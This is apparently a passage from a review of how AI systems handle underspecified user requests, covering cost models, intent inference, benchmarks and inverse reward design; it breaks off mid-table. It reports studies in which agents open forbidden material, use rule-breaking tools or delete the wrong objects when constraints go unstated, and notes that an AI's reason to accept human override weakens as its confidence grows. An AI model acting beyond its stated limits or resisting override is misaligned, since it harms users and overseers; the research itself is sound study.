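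The names of these gaps have changed between papers. Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, call them the intentionality gap (what the task should be), the instruction gap and the capability gap (what to expect). In the earlier paper, the intentionality gap was people's difficulty judging the output, and the capability gap covered what the model can do and how to break the task down. Two studies of "the capability gap" may therefore have measured different things.

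The model is influential, but the evidence for it is thin. The 2023 paper is theoretical, drawing on cognitive psychology and the features of existing tools, including ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor, and it reports no experiment with users. Subramonyam and Seifert describe their version as "based on protocols" of people prompting generative AI (in cognitive psychology, protocols are usually transcripts of people thinking aloud), but their one-page abstract gives no number of participants and no results. The team behind *ToMigo* (2026), a tool for steering AI-generated designs, had to write its own questionnaire to measure the gaps because no standard measure existed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core problem and cites a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, which found that users consistently give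 too little detail. That finding is good reason to think people underspecify their requests, but it doesn't show which of the gaps causes them to.

### The articulation barrier

In *The Articulation Barrier*, Nielsen (2023) attributes these omissions to difficulty with writing. A prompt is descriptive prose, which Nielsen says about half the population of rich countries has trouble producing. Nielsen expects that fewer than 20% of people in places like the United States and Northern Europe write well enough for advanced use of AI systems. Nielsen's best guess is 10%, but he acknowledges that precise data are lacking.

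The claim is based on surveys of adult literacy. Neoground's *Beyond the Blank Box*, a post on a company blog, reports that 26% of adults across the OECD's mostly rich member countries have literacy at Level 1 or below, and 28% in the United States. Those are large shares, but well short of half. Neoground reaches "close to half" by using another figure, that 54% of Americans aged 16 to 74 read below a sixth-grade level. The size of the barrier therefore depends heavily on which reading level counts as low.

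A bigger problem is that the OECD's survey tests reading rather than writing. Nielsen points out in *Intent by Discovery* that writing new prose is harder than reading, so reading scores would, if anything, understate how much trouble people have writing requests.

A prompt doesn't have to be as well written as an essay, because current models can usually make sense of misspelt fragments.

In 2023, Nielsen called for detailed studies of people with different literacy skills using ChatGPT. The later article repeats the claim about half the population and adds that the existence of advice on "prompt engineering" shows how serious the problem is. This is weak evidence, since professional programmers read that advice too. Anthropic also found that novices in a subject had less success with its coding agent, which suggests that knowing the subject matters, however well someone writes. Nielsen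 is probably right that the barrier exists, but its size is still a guess. The barrier also can't explain why articulate people leave so much out.

### When saying less is the sensible choice

Subramonyam and colleagues point out that it can be rational to state only the goal. Thinking a request through takes effort, and a user who needs only an adequate toast can probably get one from the model without that effort.

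Suppose the daughter could add six details to her request. For each one, the table gives the chance that the system would guess wrong, the time she would need to fix the mistake, and the time she would need to state the detail. The numbers are invented.

| Detail | Chance of a wrong guess | Minutes to put right | Expected minutes saved by saying it | Minutes to say it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
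| Only the parents are going | 50% | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| The limit is £600 | 40% | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| It is a surprise | 20% | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| Their sort of hotel | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| A late lunch on Sunday | 20% | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Forward-facing train seats | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

She should state only the first four details. That takes 11 minutes and leaves an expected 3 minutes of repairs, for a total of 14. Stating none would leave 56 minutes of repairs, and stating all six would take 16 minutes.

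If a better model halves every chance of a wrong guess, describing the hotel saves only 6 minutes and still takes 8, so she leaves it out. Her total time falls to 10.5 minutes, but the expected time spent on repairs rises from 3 minutes to 7.5. A better model can therefore leave a user with more to correct, because she has good reason to say less. This could partly explain why developers in the SWE-chat sessions kept pushing back at about the same rate while the models improved.

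The calculation assumes she knows the chances, and she probably doesn't. Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, cites research showing that people systematically overestimate how well they have communicated. Someone who does that will stop explaining too early. Minutes are also a poor measure of some mistakes, since no amount of time will restore a spoiled surprise.

### A model of the trade-off

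Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, turn this trade-off into a mathematical model and work out what happens when many people make it at once. A user has a preference θ about one feature of the result, such as the length of an abstract. Preferences across the population follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the AI knows this distribution. The user sends a signal s, which scatters around θ with variance v. The more effort the user puts in, the smaller v gets. The AI combines the signal with what it knows about people in general:

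output = (1 − w)s + wμ, where w = v / (σ² + v).

The weight w is the share of the output that comes from the population average. A user who says nothing has w = 1 and gets μ, the default. Users choose how much to say so as to minimise

expected (output − θ)² + λ × ½ ln(1/w).

The first term is the *fidelity error*, the mismatch between the output and the preference. The second is the *communication cost*, where ½ ln(1/w) measures the information conveyed and λ is the price of conveying it. Stating a preference exactly would require w = 0, and the cost would be infinite. If d is the distance between the user's preference and the average, the fidelity error works out as

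w(1 − w)σ² + w²d².

Users can also do the task themselves, with no error but at a fixed cost Γ.

Castro and colleagues prove that people fall into up to three groups, depending on how unusual their tastes are. Those near the average say nothing and accept the default. People further out explain what they want, and the more unusual their tastes, the more they say. People with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. With σ, λ and Γ all set to 1, about 61% of people accept the default, 24% explain what they want and 15% do the work themselves. The table shows four users under those settings.

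| Distance from the average taste (d) | What the user does | Average distance of the result from the average taste | Fidelity error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1.20 | Explains | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | Works alone | 2.00 | 0 |

The person at 0.85 gets the worst match because their taste is unusual enough for the default to suit them badly, but not quite unusual enough to make explaining it worthwhile.

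Results also become more alike. The person at 1.20 gets something closer to the average than they wanted, and most people get exactly the average. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than people's preferences, and that the variation shrinks further as λ rises. This happens even though the AI in the model makes no errors and has perfect information about the population. In an experiment that Castro and colleagues cite, Doshi and Hauser similarly found that stories people wrote with generative AI resembled one another more than stories people wrote alone.

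The effect can feed on itself if developers train the next AI on these outputs. When everyone uses the AI and all preferences lie within a fixed range, Castro and colleagues show that the outputs eventually become identical. People who can still do the work themselves prevent this, because their work puts unusual examples back into the training data. In simulations, adding human work from the most unusual 1% of the population kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, while adding work from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05. (The original preferences had a variance of 1.)

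Castro and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a simplification. It has only one feature, and its users can predict how the AI will respond. The users also know exactly what they want, so the model describes underexpressed details well but hardly describes the other kinds.

### Getting people to write more

If people leave things out because explaining them takes effort, a template might reduce that effort. Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested one with eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. On Peng's platform, the user states the task and a model drafts the other seven entries for the user to correct. Checking a draft is easier than writing one, so this might also help people who struggle with writing.

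Peng compared one-line requests with completed templates, rewritten as ordinary prose, on 60 tasks and three Chinese models. A language model scored how well each result served the user's goal, from 1 to 5. The average rose from 4.34 with one-line requests to 4.61 with the templates. Scores rose most for business tasks, from 3.82 to 4.50. They also rose for technical explanations, from 4.42 to 4.78, but fell for travel planning, from 4.80 to 4.53.

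Peng attributes the fall to everyone meaning much the same thing by a request for a Tokyo itinerary, so that extra constraints only give the model more to miss. The anniversary weekend makes this hard to believe. A likelier explanation is that the experiment had no actual travellers, so the judge had to infer the most likely intent behind the one-line requests. By that standard, an itinerary for a typical tourist scores well, however badly it would suit a particular couple. Peng lists the lack of an independent record of intent as a limitation, and it also makes the gains in the other two areas uncertain.

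Another problem was that the judge, DeepSeek-V3, was one of the three models under test and gave its own outputs nearly perfect scores. With those outputs excluded, the template still scored higher, 4.41 to 4.05. But in *Intent Signal Theory*, Peng reports that a model judge gave 5 to results that had lost much of the specified detail, while human raters gave the same results an average of 3.12. Some drop was to be expected because Peng had selected results with top scores, but nearly two points is a lot.

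Peng also asked 20 users of the platform how many rounds of follow-up they needed before and after adopting the template. The average fell from 3.3 to 1.1. The true reduction could be much smaller, because the users were answering from memory and Peng's own company runs the platform.

Programmers have their own version of this remedy, the specification document, a file of requirements and conventions that a coding agent reads before starting work. Its main advantage is that people can reuse it. A rule that takes ten minutes to write and saves one minute per task makes up for that time after ten tasks, so it makes sense to include details that people wouldn't bother to type into a single request. But somebody has to keep the file up to date, because an agent may follow an outdated rule as closely as a current one.

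### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

In a short essay from the late 1970s, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that people were wrong to see formal notation as a burden that machines should lift from them. The few simple rules of a formal text exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. Dijkstra also doubted that shifting work to the machine would make life easier for its users, because changing an interface can create more work on both sides of it. He gave the example of mathematics, which he said made little progress while people wrote it in words and advanced rapidly once they had symbols.

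A hotel booking form requires dates, but someone asking for a room in an ordinary sentence can leave them out and still be using good English.

Peng's experiment provides only weak evidence for or against Dijkstra's argument, although it did test templates written in JSON, a structured data format. The average score with these templates was 4.09, lower than with prose templates or even one-line requests. But a formal language helps because a program enforces its rules, and here the models read the JSON as more text. The JSON versions also had simplified content.

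A better objection to formal notation is that it can only require the details its designer thought of, so it helps little with requests that nobody planned for. It can also express a mistake precisely without making it easier to notice. For example, a payment module that charges customers twice could be written in valid code. Formal notation is most useful where people already know which details matter, and outcome-based requests are popular largely because people can make them without knowing this.

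### When more detail makes things worse

Stating more requirements can also make a model less likely to meet each one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and varied how many a prompt stated. When a prompt stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them, missing almost three per response on average, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

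Some of these requirements conflicted, but conflict didn't explain many of the losses. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%. But in a separate comparison, leaving a requirement out lowered the chance of meeting it by 22.6% on average. Stating a requirement usually makes a model more likely to meet it, but less likely to meet the others.

Leaving out what the model would do anyway helps, but developers seem to be bad at judging what that is. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt didn't mention them. A program that searched for the best set of requirements to include raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

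They also tried this on instructions for building websites that Cursor users had shared with one another, which resemble a real specification document. The original had 431 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the results met 44.1% of the requirements. A version cut to 121 tokens did slightly better, at 47.4%. The best version, at 53.5%, was longer than the original, with 654 tokens, so shorter is not always better. The models in the main tests date from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle more requirements at once, but people can also write longer documents for them.

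Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* that a single accurate detail can mislead a model. They altered programming problems by removing a constraint, making the wording vaguer or adding typing errors, then gave the original and altered versions to ten models. On HumanEval, a set of short problems, the changes corrected wrong answers only 0.40 times as often as they spoiled right ones. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems have long descriptions with examples, the ratio was 0.99, so the changes helped about as often as they hurt.

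In one of these problems, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a road network. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. The original text also gave a maximum road length of 10⁹ units, next to a warning about numbers too large for the computer to store. Given this text, a model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path and got 14 rather than the correct 11. Without the limit on road length, it solved the problem. Akli and colleagues think the limit and the warning together led the model to the wrong method, but they describe their study as exploratory, and a cause is hard to establish from one pair of answers.

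Leaving things out of a request can be risky despite the even balance on LiveCodeBench. Those problems state much of their content more than once, so a model can often recover a missing constraint from the examples. The daughter's request states each detail only once, so it is more like the short problems, where losing a detail usually did harm.

### What no amount of writing can supply

Users can only pass on answers they have. If the daughter fills in a template's "where" heading with a choice she has just made up, the system can't distinguish it from the £600 limit. When she hasn't decided on a detail, the most she can accurately write is that she hasn't decided. Peng's theory excludes this case because it treats the user's intent as fixed before the request. Castro and colleagues also exclude it, by giving each user a known θ.

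When a requirement is unknown to her, she has an answer, but it is wrong. In the notation of Castro and colleagues, suppose she believes the right value is θ′ when it is θ. Even if communicating took no effort, the AI would return θ′, leaving an error of (θ′ − θ)². If she puts the mistaken date in her request, the system also has less reason to check the family calendar than if she leaves the date out. She could ask it to check the date with her brother, but she would only think to do that if she already doubted the date.

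## How a model fills in what it was not told

A language model usually responds to an incomplete request by filling in the missing details. For the anniversary request, it produces an itinerary with a place, a date and a hotel, although the daughter mentioned none of them. It fills these in using patterns learned in training about what people who write such requests usually want.

### From a partial request to a complete result

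In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. To predict well, it has to learn what tends to go together, such as anniversary trips and special dinners. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, which gives it habits such as opening with a summary. Yang and colleagues suggest that this later training is why the models they tested met so many formatting requirements that the prompts left out.

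The model writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it, including its own. When it has written "Day 1: arrive in", it could still choose the coast or the city. Once it has written "Whitby", the restaurant, the walk and the train all have to fit Whitby. Many current models reason at length first and may compare several towns, but they still have to pick one for the itinerary. In the finished itinerary, a town the model only narrowly preferred looks as definite as one the daughter had asked for.

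### Guessing the intent

The result is roughly what one would expect from a reader who works out the likeliest intent by Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request) ∝ P(request | intent) × P(intent).

P(intent) is how common an intent is before the request is known. P(request | intent) is how likely a person with that intent is to type exactly these words. Multiplying the two for each possible intent, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each intent given the request.

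Linguists use the same rule to model human listeners. In *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), the listener combines prior beliefs with an understanding of how a speaker who is cooperative in Grice's sense chooses words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) gives an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker says "blue", which fits two of the objects. The listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else.

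The table applies the rule to the anniversary request using invented numbers. Most people who want a family trip would mention the family, so they are less likely to type the daughter's sentence.

| Reading | Share of people who want this | Chance that they type this sentence | Product | Probability given the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents go alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
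| The whole family goes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A model that always plans for the couple is right for 89% of the people who type this sentence. A model that picked between the readings at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would be right for only 80% (0.89² + 0.11²). The best way to be right as often as possible is therefore never to produce the rare reading. One user in nine then always gets the wrong trip. (Castro and colleagues' model produces uniform results for a similar reason.)

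A single word can reverse this. Suppose the daughter writes "Plan us a weekend away", and people who want a family trip are thirty times as likely as the others to use that wording. The probability that she wants a family trip is then 0.88.

The formula describes what models do without assuming that they keep a list of intents and multiply probabilities. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian models can help us understand a system that only roughly approximates them, partly because its departures from the ideal need explaining. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the two answers systematically failed to add up to 1. A model's P(intent) comes from its training material, which may not represent the people who use it.

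Older models tended toward common answers so strongly that they made errors even when the request left nothing open. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from the way models learn, and found that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reported that the accuracy of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, still ranged from 92% on the likeliest answers to 47% on the least likely. Those models are long out of date, but this tendency matters more when a request does leave something open.

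### Two correct answers, one of them missing

Suppose one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days. Their "average rental price per day" could be $2.00, the average of the daily prices ($3 and $1), or $1.50, the average price divided by the average number of days. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) gave a database request with this wording to four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. All four averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one of those also gave the other answer.

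Xu and colleagues built 204 tests of this kind. Each has an open request and two specific ones, one for each reading, so the test separates what a model can compute from what it returns. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and supply any other reading the request supported. Even so, where a model could compute both readings, it returned both for the open request in only 15% to 58% of tests, depending on the model. In 72% to 94% of the cases where a model missed a reading, it could compute that reading correctly when asked for it specifically. More skill at writing database queries would therefore have recovered few of the missing answers.

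It is hard to predict which reading a model will favour. In 61 tests about ties and counting, the models mostly took the reading that is conventional in two widely used question sets, BIRD and Spider. But when Xu and colleagues gave them ties and counting questions from BIRD itself, the models more often took the other reading, with 90 answers following it and 37 following the official one. The two readings can give very different answers. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. The official answer, 2,260, counts many accounts more than once. Counting each account once gives 55.

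### When every attempt agrees

One way to detect an unclear request is to run it several times and compare the results. Some research tools for programming do this and show the user a clarifying question only if the results differ.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption behind these tools. They gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) Python problems in their original form and in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They ran the resulting programs on the same inputs and counted two programs as the same if their outputs always matched. They measured inconsistency as the chance that two randomly chosen programs for a problem differ on a randomly chosen input. As the tools' designers would expect, this chance was higher for the underspecified versions, on average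 2.79 times that for the originals.

On between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified problems in MBPP, a set of short exercises, all ten sampled programs behaved the same way. Richter and Papadakis call this *semantic collapse*. It is harmless if the one behaviour is what the user wanted, but on 23% to 55% of these problems, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with about one in ten of the original problems. One original problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the problem's tests required the largest whole number.

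In the anniversary example, the odds favour planning for the couple by eight to one, so ten samples drawn at those odds would all do so about 31% of the time. Developers often make models less random by lowering a setting called temperature. If the choice depends on one token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds to 64 to 1, and all ten samples then agree about 86% of the time. Agreement shows that the model strongly favours a reading, but it is weak evidence that the user intended it.

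More samples reduce the chance of missing a rival reading, but they are expensive. If a reading appears with probability ε in each sample, the chance of missing it in k samples is (1 − ε)ᵏ. When ε is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP problems would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample per problem.

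They also simulated a tool that asks a question whenever the samples disagree, with a language model playing a user who knows the right answer. On the ambiguous MBPP problems, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original wording. On 23% of the problems, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions were also irrelevant, because it could only ask about differences between programs the model had written. For example, if two wrong programs treat an empty list differently, the tool will ask about empty lists.

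These rates probably overstate how often collapse hurts real users. The missing information was removed on purpose, and the study counts any reading other than the original author's as wrong, even a reasonable one. Underspecification also made almost no difference to the rate of wrong collapse on LiveCodeBench, whose problems include worked examples. Newer models still seem to have the problem, though. When Xu and colleagues drew five queries per request on 55 of their tests, no model produced both readings in more than 14 of them. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single answer from Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings in 34.

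### Missing goals and missing constraints

*AM-Bench* distinguishes wrong guesses that leave the work obviously unfinished from those that leave no visible sign in it. Each of its 48 tasks comes in a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints are either vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in all. *Completion* means that the output and the required steps are right, *compliance* means that the agent broke none of the rules in the full instructions, and *success* requires both.

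| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Goals and constraints differ most when the information is missing altogether. Agents rarely finished when they had no goal, but they finished as often as usual when they had no constraints, though they never succeeded.

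A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal because the finished work can look exactly as it should. The instructions for one scheduling task normally forbid the agent to open certain protected material. Without that rule, the agent can open the material and still deliver a good schedule. The violation appears only in the log of the agent's actions, and only a reader who knows the rule can recognize it. When a goal is missing, the agent usually leaves out a file or asks a question, and the user notices either at once.

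Missing constraints are also harder for an agent to notice than missing goals. A request without a goal is obviously incomplete, but a request that omits a constraint looks like one from a user who has none. This limits how much asking questions can help. *AM-Bench* estimates that if every question an agent asked had brought it the full instructions, success would have risen by 24.1 points on tasks with missing goals but by only 3.2 points on tasks with missing constraints.

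The 4.7% compliance figure depends heavily on the design of the tasks, which include tools that break the rules. Once the rules are removed, agents have little reason to avoid those tools. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary use.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar pattern in tasks involved in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, and the correct action was the same in all 32. When agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They were barely less willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared live system. A score based on completion can miss such errors, because it can count deleting the wrong branch as completing the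 task. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit, and the agents ran without asking for approval, so these rates apply to very vague instructions and unsupervised agents.

### Well-supported answers to a different question

Checking a result's sources can miss a wrong guess in the same way. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version of a question contained information missing from the first. People most often added a limit on scope, such as a period or population (45% of the 176), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

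Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests. In one question, for example, they replaced the drug class "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Three agents answered the full and reduced versions, and a language model scored how well each report met the needs behind the full question. Removing one scope limit or technical term lowered the score significantly in most comparisons, and removing all of this information lowered it further. Removing preferences had less effect. For the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly.

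A reader who checked the references in the report on pain relievers would therefore probably find them correct, but the report could still cover drugs the reader never meant to ask about.

The agents' search queries suggest where the missing details came from. With reduced questions, fewer of the query words came from the user, and more had not appeared in anything the agent had read so far. Wen and colleagues take these new words as a sign that the agent was relying on what it had learned in training. The evidence is indirect, since some of the new words may just be synonyms for words the agent had read.

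In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, although Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. This may be because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the gaps agents notice tend to be the serious ones.

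### Rewriting the question

If a model has the knowledge to answer a question but misinterprets it, clearer wording should improve the answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested this on four sets of factual questions. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the season or the measure of wealth. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the official answer was Manchester City.

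An off-the-shelf language model, given instructions for the task, classified between 16% and 53% of the questions in each set as underspecified. Other models then rewrote those questions to remove the gaps. On one set, HotpotQA, GPT-4o's score for matching the words of the correct answer rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons and fell slightly in the eighth.

The rewriting models had seen the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit. A system that rewrites the daughter's request has to guess her intent without seeing the answer. If it guesses that only the parents are going, the clearer version will contain the same mistake.

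### When a default beats an instruction

Leaving a detail out can also improve the result, as Akli and colleagues found with their altered programming problems. On 47 LiveCodeBench problems, deleting a constraint or making the wording vaguer helped at least two models and harmed none. On average, though, deleting a constraint lowered the share of problems solved, by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, whose descriptions are short, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench.

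Akli and colleagues read the improved answers to find out why. In some, renaming a variable seemed to stop the model from recalling a memorised solution that didn't fit. In others, replacing "graph" with "network" led it to a more suitable standard method. In terms of the formula, the original word was misleading evidence that raised the probability of the wrong reading, because the model had learned to associate it with a different problem.

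However, chance could account for many of the 47. Vaguer wording turned about 4% of all attempts from wrong to right. If those gains had been spread at random across the 1,055 problems and ten models, about 58 problems would have had two or more, and the study found 69. The individual explanations may still be correct, but the agreement between models adds little support for them.

There is firmer evidence that an instruction is wasted when the model would follow it anyway. Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as met if a model satisfied it in at least 98% of its responses. This happened in 41.1% of cases overall, 70.7% of cases involving format, and 22.9% of cases where the requirement applied only in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Most users want much the same format, so a default suits them, but the circumstances that call for a warning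 vary from one request to the next.

Whether to state a requirement also depends on how many others the prompt contains. The same study's figures for GPT-4o imply that average compliance is 98.7% with one stated requirement and falls by about 0.76 points with each one added. If the decline is steady and all requirements matter equally, adding a fifth requirement lowers compliance with the other four by a total of about 3 points, and the model meets the new one about 95.7% of the time. The fifth is therefore worth stating unless the model would meet it more than about 93% of the time without being told. For a nineteenth requirement, the total loss is about 14 points and the threshold drops to about 71%. So a requirement that the model meets 80% of the time by default is worth adding as the fifth but not as the nineteenth. The exact thresholds will differ for newer models, and a requirement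 that protects someone's safety or money should count for far more than one about style.

Defaults are also less stable than instructions. Compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as compliance with stated ones. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in small models answering multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied by 20–30% between wordings when the prompts gave no instructions, and by 2–3% when they did.

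A default can also change when the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in compliance after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, the model became 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Someone who relied on that default could have sent the same request after the update and received a different kind of answer.

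## How far a system should go beyond the words

An agent can fill in a missing detail without changing the request. In the payment example from Liu and colleagues, the agent has to go further because the request contains a mistake. The user wrote "Add a retry module to pay again", but a module that did this would charge many customers twice. The agent can carry out the request as written, or it can treat the words as evidence of what the shop needs and look for more evidence.

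A system that follows a request literally is at least predictable. If the result is wrong, the user can reread the request and see why. A system that infers the need behind the request can save users from mistakes they haven't noticed, but it can also replace what they wanted with something it made up.

### Requests as evidence

The theory behind the second approach comes from work on *reward functions*, the formulas engineers use to score a system's behaviour and so set its goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers write these formulas with particular situations in mind. A robot that later encounters a new type of terrain may do something its designer never wanted and still score well. They propose treating the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer was thinking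 about.

Applied to requests, the central formula is

P(request | objective) ∝ e^(βV).

V is how well the result would meet the person's true objective if the system followed the request literally in the situations they had in mind. β is how reliably people choose requests that serve them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they nearly always choose the best request available. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible objective, as it did for the two readings of the anniversary request, but the calculation now depends on how well the request would have worked instead of how people tend to phrase things.

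Suppose the daughter sets up an agent and tells it to book the fastest train for her commute. She could have told it to book the cheapest. Every train on her line is direct. In the table, V is 1 for an instruction that suits her objective and 0 for one that doesn't, β is 3, and the three objectives start out equally likely.

| What she might want | Chance that she says "fastest" | Probability once she has said it |
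| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed only | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Speed and few changes | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| A low price | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Her instruction nearly rules out a low price as her objective, but it gives no information about changes, because on a line with only direct trains, "fastest" serves the first two objectives equally well. If she then uses the same agent for her parents' trip, and the fastest route has two changes, the agent should recognise that she has never told it anything about changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of uncertainty to plan cautiously. Here that would mean booking a direct train that takes ten minutes longer, which is acceptable under either objective.

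The main assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states it, is that the designer picks a reward function that leads to approximately the best behaviour by the true objective, "which the designer knows implicitly". That seems reasonable for the commute, but it fails for the payment module, where the owner is wrong about how payments behave.

An agent that overlooks this can draw a perverse conclusion. Suppose 99% of shop owners want to charge each order once and 1% don't care. One owner asks for a plain retry, but could have asked for one that first checks for an earlier charge. If the agent calculates V from how payments really behave, the plain retry is worth 0 to an owner who wants single charges and 1 to an owner who doesn't care, while the checked version is worth 1 to both. With β = 3, the request raises the probability that this owner doesn't care about double charges from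 1% to about 10%. The agent should instead calculate V from what the owner believes. An owner who thinks every timeout is a failed payment would expect both versions to work equally well, so the probability stays at 1%. But the agent then has to know what the owner believes, which the formula doesn't supply.

*Assistance games* extend the idea from a single instruction to a whole interaction. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others set out the basic version in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a system are both rewarded for meeting the person's objective, which only the person knows. The system can learn about the objective from anything the person does, including answering a question, correcting a draft or pressing stop. While the system is uncertain about the objective, it has a good reason to let the person overrule it, since the person probably has information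 the system lacks. That reason gets weaker as the system becomes more confident, whether or not it is right about the objective.

### The TiGanEval experiment

Liu and colleagues tested how well current agents use requests as evidence. Their test, TiGanEval, distinguishes the true requirements, the requirements stated in the instruction, and the *inferred requirements*, which are the agent's working estimate of the true ones. The agent starts this estimate from the instruction and should revise it as it reads the logs. They call an agent *outcome aligned* if it meets all the true requirements when the instruction states only some of them.

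An agent can learn about a missing requirement by finding it in the project, or from a user who notices the consequences of leaving it out and complains. In the payment example, relying on the user's complaint means that customers pay twice before the agent learns about the requirement.

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as designing a machine learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements, and an agent can discover all of them from the project's code and records or by running experiments. The team used AI agents to build the tasks from fully specified ones, and people reviewed and repaired every task. Each task also has a partial instruction, which covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

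GPT-5.6-Terra plays the user. It has only the information that the instruction's author would have, and it answers "I don't know" if the agent asks about anything else. When a delivery fails, it receives a description of one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new message about it. It never receives the requirements or the score. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of its messages five times each and found that 96% conveyed only what the user had observed.

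Each agent worked under three conditions. In the *full* condition, the instruction stated all five requirements and the agent could deliver once. In the *partial* condition, the agent received the incomplete instruction and could deliver up to four times, and a prompt told it to treat the user's messages as evidence. In the *literal* condition, the agent received the same incomplete instruction and had to treat it as the complete specification. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the eight leading models met all five requirements.

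| Model | Full | Partial, first delivery | Partial, within four deliveries | Literal, first delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
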